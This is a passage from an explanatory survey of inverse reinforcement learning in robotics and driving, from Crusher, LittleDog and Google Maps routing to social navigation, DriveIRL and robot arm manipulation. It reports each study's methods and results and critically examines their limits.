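The team then had Crusher drive two courses of about 6 km with each map. With the learned map it drove slightly farther but over easier ground, and the total cost, as measured by the vehicle's onboard cost function, was 23 per cent lower on one course and 15 per cent lower on the other. Engineers had tuned that function by hand, and it had performed well in many earlier tests. Learned overhead maps became the default in 2007 and 2008, and Crusher drove more than 600 km with them in tests that the project's sponsor monitored.

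The onboard cost function was harder to beat. Engineers had been improving it for more than three years, making 145 changes to its structure and over 300 to its parameters, according to the version-control logs. Silver and colleagues estimated that this took hundreds of hours. For the learned replacement, operators drove Crusher by remote control for about 3 km, which took a few hours in all. The team compared the systems over more than 150 km, with 295 legs between waypoints for each. The best learned version was a little faster, at 3.39 metres per second against 3.24, and switched between forward and reverse less often. Operators made 0.030 emergency stops per leg with it and 0.027 with the hand-tuned version, a difference that was not statistically significant.

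Inverse reinforcement learning mainly saved labour. When engineers changed a sensor or a feature, they could reprocess the recorded drives and relearn the costs without new demonstrations. But the few hours of driving were enough only because other people had already built the planners and the perception software, which supplied features such as the height of objects and the density of laser returns at wheel level.

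The learned costs also depended on the planner used to learn them, so they can't be read as measurements of how dangerous the ground is. Crusher had a long-range planner that ignored the vehicle's turning limits and a short-range one that accounted for them. When the researchers learned the costs using only the long-range planner, Crusher drove more aggressively, and operators made twice as many emergency stops as with the hand-tuned costs. The learned costs were high enough to bend a long-range path around an obstacle but too low to make the short-range planner swerve.

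The learned costs also reflect the demonstrator's purpose. *Solving Real Problems on a Real System* recounts an earlier experiment in which Ratliff and colleagues demonstrated "stealthy" driving, and the planner learned to prefer covered ground with heavy vegetation.

Silver and colleagues learned preferences between kinds of ground, but not between kinds of motion, such as a preference for gentle turns over sharp ones. Abbeel, Dolgov, Ng and Thrun had studied preferences between motions in *Apprenticeship Learning for Motion Planning with Application to Parking Lot Navigation* (2008). Silver and colleagues describe that investigation as brief and separate from the problem of perception. They hoped to learn both kinds of preference together from the same demonstrations.

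### Twenty footsteps for LittleDog

LittleDog is a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics that weighs about 3 kg and has 15 cm legs. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, gave identical robots to several teams and tested how well each team's software could get the robot across terrain with obstacles that were large compared with its legs. A good foothold depends on the slope and roughness of the ground and on how stable the robot will be, so the software again needs a cost function that weighs these factors. But even an expert finds it hard to demonstrate a whole crossing footstep by footstep.

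In 2007, Kolter, Abbeel and Ng, in *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion*, got around this by letting the teacher give advice at two levels. The teacher specifies a path for the robot's body and, separately, marks a better foothold in places where the robot has stepped badly. To combine the two, the researchers assumed that the reward of a body position is the average reward of the footholds that go with it:

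R(body position) = average of w · φ(foothold)

The same weights w have to fit both kinds of advice. They must score the demonstrated path higher than any other path, and a marked foothold higher than any other that the foot could reach. The algorithm searches for these weights much as maximum margin planning does.

The whole training set was one path and 20 footholds on fairly easy terrain, and it took about ten minutes to collect. The robot then crossed that terrain in 31 seconds and a much harder one in 35. When trained on only the footholds, it took a roundabout route across the harder terrain and needed 46 seconds. When trained on only the path, or not trained, it fell over.

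Kolter and colleagues had earlier spent several weeks tuning a controller by hand. None of their attempts significantly outperformed the learned controller, and many did much worse. They give no times for those attempts, and one training terrain and one test terrain are not much evidence about rough ground in general. The engineers chose the features and the division into two levels. They also ruled out footholds the leg could not reach and movements that would hit an obstacle, so the robot did not have to learn to avoid those.

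*The Stanford LittleDog* (Kolter and Ng, 2010) describes Stanford's final system, which used learned costs for both the body's route and the footholds but relied on engineering for much of the rest. A motion-capture system tracked the robot from outside, and the software received a scanned three-dimensional model of the terrain. Handwritten rules chose between walking, trotting and special manoeuvres, partly based on a terrain label that the organisers supplied. The software could also replan within one or two control cycles when a foot slipped. *Optimization And Learning For Rough Terrain Legged Locomotion* (Zucker, Ratliff and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar mix of learning and engineering in another LittleDog system. A simple form of inverse optimal control saved the team much of the work of designing costs, while replanning, reflexes and feedback control made the system robust.

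Even when the weights were learned, someone still had to design the features. *Learning locomotion over rough terrain using terrain templates* (2009) identified this as a significant effort in earlier work on footholds, and proposed using small height maps of the ground under the foot to replace some of that work.

### Neural cost maps and recent field tests

Neural networks offered a more general way to reduce the work on features. In papers from 2016 and 2017, Wulfmeier and colleagues applied their neural-network form of maximum entropy IRL to path planning in cities. Part of their work was on adding engineers' knowledge to the costs the network learned. Such a cost map shows where a vehicle can drive, which is only part of driving among other road users.

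Researchers are still developing the approach for off-road navigation. In *Trailblazer*, Viswanath, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) describe a system that learns cost maps from satellite images, laser data and expert demonstrations. Its planner is differentiable, so the system can trace an error in the planned path back to the costs that produced it. They report that it performed robustly in extensive field tests without manual tuning.

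In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed comparison. They trained a neural network on about four hours of expert driving in a full-size all-terrain vehicle. It predicts a cost and a safe speed for every patch of ground within a 100 m square. It learns the costs using a maximum entropy objective and a loop like Crusher's. The network also learns to fill in parts of the map that the sensors have not yet seen. The correct answers come from later in the same drive, so nobody has to label them.

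In tests on recorded drives from two sites, adding the second task while keeping the same demonstrations reduced the average distance score between planned and driven paths from 1.77 to 1.39 at one site and from 1.54 to 1.40 at the other. Without the second task, the large network did worse than a much smaller one. Triest and colleagues conclude that a large network is hard to train from demonstrated paths alone.

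The vehicle then drove a snowy course of about 1.4 km. One competing method used a cost function that engineers had designed for an earlier system, and IRL adjusted only its coefficients. With this hand-designed function, the vehicle averaged 5.23 metres per second and the safety operator intervened once, for a collision. With the best fully learned version, it averaged 4.49 metres per second, with one intervention and no collisions. A learned version without the map-filling task needed four interventions.

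The researchers' claim of 80 per cent fewer navigation errors rests on these counts, which are too small to rank the methods. The run did expose a weakness in the basic learned map. It gave too low a cost to traffic cones on the trail, which had not appeared in the training drives, and the vehicle drove into them. The version that avoided the cones used a rule the engineers had added themselves. The rule raised the cost of any patch where the network was uncertain, by averaging the highest of its possible predicted costs.

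Nobody can check such costs against a true answer. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) notes that traversability depends on the robot, the terrain and the operator's preferences, none of which has a standard label. The researchers therefore scored cost maps against 356 driven paths averaging 412 m. Because several routes are usually acceptable, they had the planner propose four paths on each map and scored the one nearest to the driven path. A good score means that the planner, using the map, proposed a path close to the driver's, which may not have been the safest or quickest.

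When a legged robot learns from people walking, the difference between their bodies is a problem. In *Watch Your STEPP*, Ægidius, Hadjivelichkov and colleagues (2025) taught the four-legged robot ANYmal to judge terrain from recordings of people walking, and tested it indoors and outdoors. Their method, which is not IRL, trains a network to reconstruct the appearance of ground that people walked on. The robot treats ground that the network reconstructs badly as unfamiliar and possibly hazardous. *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (2026) points out that such demonstrations do not measure how much the robot's own feet will slip, how hard the ground will push back or how much energy a step will take. The same objection would apply to an IRL method that learned from people walking. *Learning Autonomy* (2025) argues that methods that learn from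 human driving model the contact between tyres and terrain well, but often miss the higher-level reasoning that difficult ground requires.

### Suggesting routes to people

The largest application of IRL to path choice is outside robotics, in navigation apps. The app suggests a route and a person drives, so the software doesn't have to steer, balance or detect hazards. The mathematics is nearly the same as for a robot planning a route. Each stretch of road is a state, each permitted turn is an action, and a turn always leads where the map shows.

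Ziebart and colleagues had already treated routing this way in their study of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Fifteen years later, Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied IRL to a worldwide road network with about 200 million states. They trained on about 110 million trips that Google Maps users had made with navigation switched on, and tested on trips from different dates.

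For route planning, a reward has a practical advantage over a policy because the computer can calculate the reward of every stretch of road once, store the results and use an ordinary route search for each request. A policy would have to run again for every step of every requested route, which Barnes and colleagues considered too much computation for many online services.

Training was the difficult part. Maximum entropy IRL takes into account every possible route to the destination, which is slow on a large map. Maximum margin planning considers only the best route, which is fast but copes badly with inconsistent drivers. The researchers' new method, receding-horizon inverse planning, combines the two. It starts from the value of the best route onward from each place s, and then updates the values H times:

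v₀(s) = total reward of the best route from s to the destination

vₕ(s) = log Σₐ exp( r(s, a) + vₕ₋₁(s′) )

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking turn a, and s′ is the place it leads to. The second line gives a place a higher value when it has several good routes onward. If two onward routes each have a total reward of −10, the best-route value is −10, while the formula gives about −9.3. The model spreads its predictions over many possible turns for the next H steps, then assumes the driver takes the best route. With H at zero, the method is essentially maximum margin planning, and with no limit on H it is maximum entropy IRL. In the researchers' tests, setting H to 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 per cent faster than standard maximum entropy IRL. They suggest that people may plan in a similar way, weighing nearby options in detail and approximating the rest, but they did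 not test this.

Several other changes made the problem manageable. The team divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. Merging road segments that had only one way out and splitting up the most complicated junctions together made training 2.7 times as fast, with almost no loss of accuracy. Starting from the best-route values also saved time. The final worldwide model still took 1.4 years of processing time on graphics chips, spread over a large cluster.

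Barnes and colleagues report a relative improvement of 16 to 24 per cent in route quality, measured as the share of suggested routes that exactly match the route the traveller took. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, a 16 per cent improvement. For mopeds, scooters and other two-wheelers, they rose from 44.8 to 55.6 per cent, a 24 per cent improvement. The abstract describes the whole range as global, but the two-wheeler data covered only nine metropolitan areas. The measure does not record whether people arrived sooner or more safely, or liked the route better. It also counts a route that differs at a single junction as a failure. When measured by overlap with the travelled route, the improvement for driving was smaller, from 69.1 to 72.1 per cent.

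The comparison was with a sensible hand-made system, which took the fastest predicted route and added penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The results for driving in the nine metropolitan areas show where the improvement over that system came from:

| How the system scored roads | Exact matches | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted travel time only | 40.3% | 65.7% |
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 68.2% |
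| Learned weights on road features | 45.5% | 69.7% |
| Neural network on road features | 46.3% | 69.6% |
| A separate learned weight for every stretch of road | 49.3% | 71.0% |
| Neural network plus separate weights | 50.3% | 70.9% |

The table's rows for learned rewards all use the new receding-horizon method. When the team instead learned weights on road features with LEARCH, the method used on Crusher, exact matches came to 42.4 per cent, slightly below the hand-tuned penalties. The better IRL methods performed about equally well. With the most flexible reward, maximum entropy IRL reached 50.1 per cent, against 50.3 for the receding-horizon method. The researchers used a looser threshold for statistical significance (p below 0.122) than the usual 0.05.

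Giving every stretch of road its own weight helped much more. Such weights can capture local knowledge that no general feature contains. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly treated a road as private because it had a gate, which never closes. The model learned from people's trips to cancel the penalty. This is valuable in a navigation app, but the correction applies only to that road and doesn't help with roads that nobody has driven. The weights on road features, which gave the smaller gain, resemble a general preference. But the models for different regions lost accuracy elsewhere, and all of them started from the hand-tuned penalties.

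Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the learned rewards will not reflect what travellers prefer, because the data still contained poor routes after filtering. The travellers were also using navigation when they were recorded, so many were probably following a route the app had suggested. Accepting a suggested route is weaker evidence of a preference than choosing one without help.

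## What have robots and cars learned about moving among people?

Unlike trees and ditches, people move while a robot plans a path around them, and they change course in response to what it does. They also follow customs. In a corridor, they keep a certain distance, tend to pass on one side, and avoid walking between two people who are together. Of everything robots have learned through IRL, these customs come closest to norms, which are shared standards of what people may, must or must not do.

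### Predicting where a pedestrian is going

In *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (2009), Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues applied maximum entropy IRL to pedestrians. They assumed that people walk fairly efficiently towards a destination, and used recorded movements to learn a cost function over features of the surroundings. If somebody moves a table, the computer can use the same cost function to predict new paths, whereas a record of where people used to walk would be out of date.

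The robot also has to infer the destination. Ziebart and colleagues' earlier work on taxi routes had supplied a rule for this, based on Bayes' theorem. For a person who has walked from A to B, the probability of each possible destination C is proportional to

P(C) × exp(−cost of the path so far) × Z(B→C) / Z(A→C)

P(C) is the probability of destination C before the person set off, and Z(B→C) is the sum of exp(−cost) over all paths from B to C. Suppose a hotel guest comes in at a door that is 10 m from the lift and 10 m from the café. Each metre costs 1, and only the shortest path to each place counts. After walking 4 m, the guest is 6 m from the lift and 8 m from the café. A trip through this point is still 10 m long to the lift, but 12 m long to the café, a detour of 2 m. The two destinations therefore get weights of 1 and exp(−2), or about 0.14. If they were equally likely to begin with,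 there is now an 88 per cent chance that the guest is going to the lift.

A robot can use such predictions to plan paths that balance its travel time against disruption to pedestrians. The learned costs describe how people use the space, but they do not determine how long a robot should wait to keep out of someone's way.

### Passing in a corridor

Two people who meet in a corridor each adjust to the other, so predicting one person's path and then planning around it misses how that person will respond to the plan. In *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues at the University of Freiburg applied the maximum entropy formula to joint trajectories, each of which contains a path for every person and for the robot.

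The researchers chose five features, drawing on earlier studies of pedestrians. Three are travel time, squared speed and squared acceleration. The other two penalise closeness to other people and to obstacles. They use one divided by the squared distance, so a moment spent half a metre from somebody counts four times as much as one spent a metre away.

Gradually changing a pass on the left into a pass on the right would involve paths on which the two people collide, so an algorithm that improves paths in small steps gets stuck on whichever side it started. The Freiburg model therefore first assigns a probability to each combination of sides, and then to the paths within that combination. The features for the first step are the side of passing, whether somebody walks through a group, and the score of the best joint trajectory available.

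Suppose that in one building, eight pairs of people in ten pass on the right when both sides are equally convenient. To match that 4 to 1 ratio, the model must score passing on the right higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. If path costs have a weight of 1, the robot will keep right unless passing on the left would reduce the combined cost of time, effort and closeness by more than 1.39. In a building where people keep left, the same method would learn the opposite. The method would also produce 1.39 if people kept right only to avoid a door that was missing from the map, and the number doesn't show whether anyone minds when a visitor passes on the wrong side.

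The demonstrations came from a laboratory and a hotel entrance. In the laboratory, the researchers recorded four people for an hour in an area of about 11 by 8 m. The participants read and memorised newspaper articles posted at numbered locations, and all walked to the next location at a signal, so they often had to get past one another. This produced 81 joint trajectories. A 12-minute recording of the hotel entrance provided another 71, each with three to five pedestrians.

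Kretzschmar and colleagues compared their model with three others: an earlier version of their own, a "social forces" model in which pedestrians repel each other, and a method based on the velocities that would lead to a collision. They fitted the last two to the same features as the new model. On trajectories held back from training, the new model predicted people's positions more accurately on both data sets. It also matched the features better, but the researchers point out that this comparison favours their model because it was the only one designed to match features.

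They also asked ten people to watch animated trajectories and say whether each came from a human or an algorithm. The judges took 68 per cent of the new model's trajectories for human, compared with 40 per cent for the earlier version, 35 per cent for social forces and 79 per cent for real human trajectories. These results suggest that the model's movements look fairly natural. But the judges only watched animations, and nobody asked them whether they would feel comfortable walking past a machine that moved like this.

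### A wheelchair that gives way

The researchers then put the model on a robotic wheelchair, which detected pedestrians with laser scanners. They assumed the wheelchair knew each pedestrian's destination, so these trials did not test how well the model inferred destinations. The wheelchair recalculated the most likely joint trajectory five times a second and followed its own part.

In one trial, the wheelchair and a pedestrian approached each other in a corridor with an obstacle in the middle. The wheelchair planned for them to pass the obstacle on opposite sides. The pedestrian insisted on the wheelchair's side, so the wheelchair gave way and switched to the other. It had no feature for yielding, but once the pedestrian had committed to that side, the lowest-cost joint trajectory had the wheelchair move over. The result would have been the same whether the pedestrian had a good claim to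 that side or was being rude.

In another trial, two people walking side by side blocked a hallway. A planner that treats people as fixed obstacles finds no path and stops, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. The Freiburg model allows for people making room, so the wheelchair kept going and got past them. To measure the benefit, the researchers simulated ten encounters and compared their method with a conventional planner that assumed pedestrians would keep a constant velocity. They ran the conventional planner with two settings for the distance it had to keep.

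| Method | Closest distance to a pedestrian | Average speed | Time steps blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 0.34 m | 0.56 m/s | 0% |
| Conventional planner, 0.2 m setting | 0.16 m | 0.49 m/s | 1% |
| Conventional planner, 0.8 m setting | 0.38 m | 0.27 m/s | 60% |

The learned model kept nearly as much distance as the cautious planner without freezing. Its small speed advantage over the bolder planner means little, because the researchers limited the conventional planner to 0.5 m/s. A bigger problem is that the simulated pedestrians replayed the movements of two real people who had been walking around a third person, so they had already made room. This favours a method that assumes cooperation, and the test cannot show whether people would make the same room for a wheelchair.

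Kretzschmar and colleagues acknowledge that they assume people cooperate, which they expect to hold in an ordinary office but not in an evacuation, where people put themselves first. For cases where a robot should not behave like a pedestrian, they suggest that a person steer it by remote control through some encounters, from which the same algorithm can learn. A hospital could use this method to teach a robot to be more deferential than people are to one another, but whoever held the controls would then set the standard.

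A robot can also respect only what it can detect. The feature for walking through a group depends on the robot recognising who belongs together, and a robot that cannot tell when someone is looking at a screen cannot learn to avoid crossing in front of them. Engineers therefore limit which customs a robot can learn when they decide what it will detect, before any learning starts.

More recent work has reduced the number of demonstrations needed and the reliance on hand-chosen features. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a neural network that learns cost maps from a few demonstrations, using the shape of the surroundings and people's trajectories. The robot samples a path from the map, and a separate controller for moving through crowds carries it out. When the robot met a person in a narrow crossing in a photorealistic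 simulation, it yielded to oncoming traffic and avoided deadlocks, although nobody had written a rule for either. The test covered one type of encounter with one simulated person, and part of the behaviour may come from the crowd controller.

### Fitting a planner to human drivers

Driving has more written rules than walking through a corridor, but drivers still differ in how closely they follow other cars and how hard they brake. In 2015 Markus Kuderer and Wolfram Burgard, who had both worked on the Freiburg pedestrian models, joined Shilpa Gulati in using feature-based IRL to learn individual driving styles. They wanted people to be able to demonstrate the style they wanted by driving the car, instead of adjusting a long list of settings. Some people like brisk acceleration and others find it unpleasant, so the right style here is whichever one the person prefers.

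Companies have a more practical reason to use IRL, because tuning a self-driving car's cost function by hand takes a lot of simulation and road testing. Fan, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, automated the tuning for Apollo, the driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu. Their algorithm is rank-based: it looks for a reward under which the human driver's trajectory ranks above the alternatives. It is also conditional, comparing trajectories only within the same situation, so a drive on an empty road is not ranked above one in a traffic jam. The framework collects and labels the driving data automatically. Fan and colleagues report good performance in simulation and on public roads. As with the Crusher vehicle, IRL tuned a planner that engineers had already built.

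DriveIRL is a planner from the self-driving company Motional. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) call it the first learning-based planner to drive a car in dense urban traffic using IRL. At each moment, it plans in three stages.

1. A hand-built generator proposes trajectories, usually between 50 and 150. They follow the planned route and range from hard braking, at 5 metres per second squared, to moderate acceleration, at 1.5.
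2. A hand-built safety filter removes those that could lead to a collision.
3. A neural network scores the rest, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

Only the third stage learns from people. The network is tiny by current standards, with about 88,700 adjustable parameters. The engineers defined its inputs: the time until a possible collision, the distance and speed of the road user ahead, the sharpest change in acceleration, the strongest sideways acceleration, agreement with the speed limit, and continuity with the car's last second of motion.

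Training uses the maximum entropy formula, with the candidate trajectories in place of all possible ones. Since the list is short, the computer can calculate the sum directly, without the repeated planning that makes other forms of IRL slow. In everyday driving, the car goes straight ahead about 90 per cent of the time. To compensate, the researchers multiplied the penalty for each example by (1 − P)², where P is the probability the model already gives to what the expert did. An example with P = 0.9 keeps 1 per cent of its penalty and one with P = 0.1 keeps 81 per cent, so training concentrates on the situations the model still gets wrong.

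DriveIRL's data set contained 182,032 scenarios of 11 seconds each, or about 556 hours, recorded in central Las Vegas. The researchers used three fifths of them for training. Because they mainly wanted DriveIRL to follow other cars well, they removed every scenario in which the expert driver changed lanes or strayed far from the lane. DriveIRL therefore had plenty of data on how much distance an expert leaves to the car in front, but none on when it is acceptable to push into a gap or polite to let somebody else in.

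In tests on recorded traffic, the researchers removed one feature at a time. Removing the time to collision raised the measured collision rate from 0.001 to 0.055 and the tailgating rate from 0.015 to 0.070. Removing the speed limit feature raised the tailgating rate to 0.028 and lowered the overall safety score from 0.925 to 0.881. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react, so a car that drove more slowly than the expert might be hit from behind by traffic that would have braked in reality. The comparison still shows how much the learned behaviour depends on what the engineers thought to measure.

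Motional then tested the planner on the Las Vegas Strip. The car drove fully autonomously in heavy traffic, including when other drivers cut in or the car ahead braked abruptly, and through hotel pick-up and drop-off zones. This is a substantial achievement for a method that had mostly run in simulators or on recorded data.

### What the safety filter takes away from the reward

DriveIRL's filter makes assumptions about how other road users will move, and accepts a trajectory only if the car could begin it and still have a safe way to continue. Suppose, for illustration, that the car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary vehicle 40 m ahead, and the safe continuation is to brake at 5 m/s². If the car holds its speed for one second, it covers 15 m and then needs 22.5 m to stop. The total is 37.5 m, so the filter accepts the trajectory. If the car instead accelerates at 1.5 m/s² for that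 second, it covers 15.75 m and then needs about 27.2 m to stop. The total is nearly 43 m, so the filter rejects the trajectory, even though the car would not hit anything during the first second.

The most important norm of driving, not hitting people, is therefore a fixed limit here. If the filter works, the learned reward cannot trade a higher risk of collision for a smoother ride. Phan-Minh and colleagues designed the system this way so that training could focus on things that are hard to write down, such as speed profiles and clearances. That was sensible, but it makes the drive on the Strip weak evidence that a reward learned from good drivers would prevent collisions by itself.

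The hand-built parts also make it hard to say how much IRL contributed compared with simpler imitation. Errors compound less in DriveIRL than in plain copying, but the researchers partly credit the generator, whose trajectories all lead back towards the centre of the lane. Adding noise to the training data also raised the safety score from 0.850 to 0.925. With a short list of candidates, the basic training formula is the same one engineers use to teach a classifier to pick out the expert's trajectory, so one could reasonably describe DriveIRL as imitating whole trajectories.

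It is an open question whether IRL still does better than imitation trained on very large amounts of driving data. A fair test would give both methods the same recordings, the same candidates and the same filter. Otherwise, one method might do better only because it had a better candidate generator.

### A car that plans for its effect on other drivers

DriveIRL predicts the movements of other road users with simple models, such as one in which a pedestrian keeps walking at the same velocity. In *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) also generate candidate trajectories and score them with maximum entropy IRL, but they predict separately for each candidate what other road users will do. This improved both the predictions and the choice of plan, and the chosen plans were close to human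 driving. The improvement makes sense because a driver behind responds differently to a car that pulls out than to one that waits.

Once a car can predict how people will respond to it, it can also choose the response it wants. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), made use of this. They objected that cars which only predict other drivers and stay out of their way become defensive and hard to read. In their method, IRL is applied to the other driver. It produces a reward function for that person, as a weighted sum of features, and the car's planner then works on two levels:

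human's response = the actions that maximise the human's inferred reward, given what the car does

car's plan = the actions that maximise the car's own reward, given the human's response

According to the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020), the data used to infer the human's reward came from a driving simulator.

Suppose a self-driving car is planning a lane change. Waiting for a gap would reduce its reward by 3 because of the delay. Merging immediately in front of another driver would not reduce its reward, provided she brakes. Under her inferred reward function, braking would reduce her reward by 1 and a collision would reduce it by 100, so the planner predicts that she will brake, and the car merges. The planner uses her reward function only to predict what she will tolerate, and does not count her loss of 1 when choosing what the car does.

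Sadigh and colleagues demonstrated manoeuvres of this kind. In one, the car merges ahead of a human driver, anticipating that the human will brake. In others, it gets someone to slow down, speed up or change lane. At a junction with four stop signs, the car backs up slightly, anticipating that the human will then go first. Backing up looks considerate, but the same calculation produces both it and the merge, depending on the reward the engineers give the car. A later version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), also has the car act in ways that help it learn about the other driver's internal state.

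People constantly influence each other on the road, and a car that never did so might wait at a busy junction for hours. But human drivers also hold one another to standards about how far they may go. The car has an accurate model of how a person will react but no rule about whether it may provoke that reaction, and learning what someone wants does not by itself give a machine a reason to let them have it.

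An engineer can give the car a reason to consider the other driver by adding a courtesy term by hand. This term increases the car's cost by λ (lambda) times the cost it imposes on the other driver. In the example, merging then costs the car λ × 1 and waiting still costs 3, so the car merges only if λ is below 3. If the other driver would have to brake hard, at a cost of 5, the car merges only if λ is below 0.6.

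The engineer could also treat courtesy as one more feature and use IRL to estimate its weight, λ, from recorded traffic. This might well predict human driving better than a purely selfish model, because many drivers make room for others. The estimate would describe how much inconvenience drivers on those roads, including the pushy ones, spare each other on average. It would not distinguish between a driver who lets someone merge because it is that person's turn and one who does so to avoid damage to their own car, since both leave the same record and raise λ by the same amount.

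## Can robot arms learn tasks from inferred rewards?

Cars and wheelchairs mostly avoid contact, but a robot arm has to touch things, and contact is difficult to model. Whether a cup slides, tips or stays put depends on friction, its weight and exactly where the fingers land. Engineers therefore rarely have a dynamics model that a planner can use to work out the best behaviour for each provisional reward. They also lack ready-made features. Crusher's perception software could supply the height of an obstacle, but even a 64 by 64 pixel colour image consists of 12,288 numbers, none of which directly gives the cup's position.

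Without a model, the robot has to learn what works by trial and error. Solving the control problem again after every adjustment to the reward would require a real arm to practise again, and someone would have to put the objects back after every attempt.

### Comparing players instead of modelling the game

Recorded human behaviour can be used when no model is available. In *Learning Strategies in Table Tennis using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Muelling, Boularias and colleagues (2014) used recorded rallies to infer what a good player is trying to achieve when choosing where to send the ball. They searched for reward weights under which the expert's rallies scored higher than those of weaker players. This avoided computing the best play for a provisional reward, which would have required a model of the human opponent that was too hard to build.

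Seven people each played the same skilled opponent while 16 cameras tracked the ball and the players' upper bodies. Only one beat him when both sides played to win, and the researchers treated that player as the expert. They chose the features by hand, including where the ball bounced, its speed and angle, and its distance from the opponent's racket. They left out spin, which is hard to measure, and had the players use rackets that produced none.

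To test the inferred rewards, Muelling and colleagues left one player out of the training data at a time and compared that player's average score with the expert's, ignoring who won each rally. With one of the three methods, the two lowest-scoring beginners fell short of the expert by 1.24 and 1.16, and the other skilled player by 0.33. One beginner fell short by only 0.07, despite losing to the opponent 17 points to 33. The researchers suggest that this beginner chose shots much as the expert did but played them badly, or that the features missed a difference between the two.

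The weights also pointed to a tactic in which the expert played diagonally to the opponent's backhand, drawing him to one side, and then sent the ball away from him. With data from only one expert and one opponent, we can't tell whether this tactic works well in general or only against this opponent.

The IRL part of Muelling's (2013) doctoral thesis used matches between people, and no robot took part. The thesis also reports that a real robot played a cooperative game with a person, but the robot used a library of demonstrated hitting movements.

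### Placing plates and pouring almonds

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, used IRL on a real arm by having the robot practise while the computer was still learning the cost. They started from the maximum entropy formula, whose Z is the total of exp(−cost) over all possible motions. An arm with seven joints has far too many motions to add up, so they estimated Z from the ones the robot had tried:

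Z ≈ average over the tried motions of exp(−cost) / q

Here q is the probability that the robot's controller would produce that motion. Dividing by q corrects for the controller producing some motions more often than others.

The estimate of Z is accurate only if the robot has tried some good motions. Suppose an arm has 1,000 possible motions, one with a cost of 0 and the rest with a cost of 10. The true Z is about 1.05, nearly all of it from the one good motion. A controller that picks motions at random will probably miss that motion in 100 tries, and the estimate will then be about 0.05. If the controller has learned to make the good motion half the time, 100 tries will give an estimate close to 1.05. The method therefore improves the controller and the cost together.

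1. Run the current controller on the robot a few times and keep the recordings.
2. Adjust the cost, a neural network, to make the demonstrations more probable compared with everything the robot has tried.
3. Improve the controller a little under the new cost, using a simple model of the dynamics fitted to the recordings.
4. Repeat.

A neural network can represent many costs that fit the same demonstrations, so Finn and colleagues favoured costs that change at a steady rate during a motion and fall as a demonstration proceeds. These preferences suit tasks that end in a definite state, such as a plate standing in a rack.

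They tested the method on a PR2, a research robot with two arms. A person guided one arm by hand through each task 20 to 30 times. In the first task, the robot had to place a plate gently in a particular slot of a dish rack. A hand-written cost function made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. After 90 five-second practice motions with guided cost learning, the robot succeeded every time at a rack position between the demonstrated ones. The learned cost also worked when they used it to train new controllers for other positions. Relative entropy IRL, an earlier method that Muelling and colleagues had also used, never succeeded.

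The second task was to pour almonds from one cup into another that the robot had to find with its camera. A separately trained network reduced each image to a few points, because the researchers had tried to learn a cost from raw pixels and failed. When the robot learned the cost and the controller together for a new cup position, 84.7 per cent of the almonds ended up in the cup. When the researchers used a finished cost to train a new controller, 34 per cent did.

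The learned cost for pouring was accurate only near the motions the robot had already tried. Finn and colleagues point out that one can keep the controller and discard the cost. This is reasonable if the robot only needs to pour almonds into a cup, but it gives up the chance to use the inferred reward in a new setting.

### Learning from camera images in 40 minutes

In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026), Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues describe MPAIL2, which they call the first IRL method to learn visual manipulation on a real robot from scratch. It uses no pre-trained networks or simulator. It receives the camera images and joint readings from each demonstration, but not the operator's commands. Earlier IRL methods could need thousands of practice runs. In one of the group's block-pushing tasks, a run took about 20 seconds, including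 the reset and the learning, so 3,000 runs would take nearly 17 hours.

MPAIL2 trains five neural networks together. An encoder compresses the images and joint readings into 512 numbers, and a dynamics network predicts how an action will change those numbers. These two make up the world model. A reward network scores each change from one moment to the next, a value network estimates how much reward will follow, and a policy network suggests actions.

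About ten times a second, the robot decides what to do next.

1. The encoder compresses what the sensors currently register.
2. The planner draws up 512 plans of seven actions each. The policy suggests about 25 of them, and the rest are random variations on the planner's current best guess.
3. The dynamics network predicts where each plan would lead.
4. The planner adds up the predicted rewards along each plan, plus the value of the last predicted state.
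5. It shifts its guess towards the 64 best plans, repeats the search five times in all, and carries out the first action.

The score in step 4 is

score = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ⁶r₆ + γ⁷Q

The r's are the predicted rewards, γ is the discount factor of 0.99, and Q is the estimated value of what comes after the plan ends. The plan's seven actions cover only about 0.7 seconds, so without Q the robot would have little reason to reach for a block that takes several seconds to pick up and move.

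After each practice run, the computer updates all five networks using the demonstrations and all the robot's attempts so far. The world model learns to predict what followed each recorded action. The reward network learns to score changes seen in the demonstrations highly and those from the robot's own attempts low, as in adversarial imitation. A penalty keeps the reward from varying too sharply between similar situations. The value network then learns from the new rewards, and the policy learns to suggest plans that score well.

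Each part of this design helps handle a reward that keeps changing while the robot learns. The world model trains only on prediction, not on reward. In simulation, when the researchers let the reward and value training alter the encoder too, its encodings of the demonstrations became almost identical in four runs out of five. While that lasted, the reward network could not distinguish good behaviour from bad. The average number of successes during training fell from 244 to 100.

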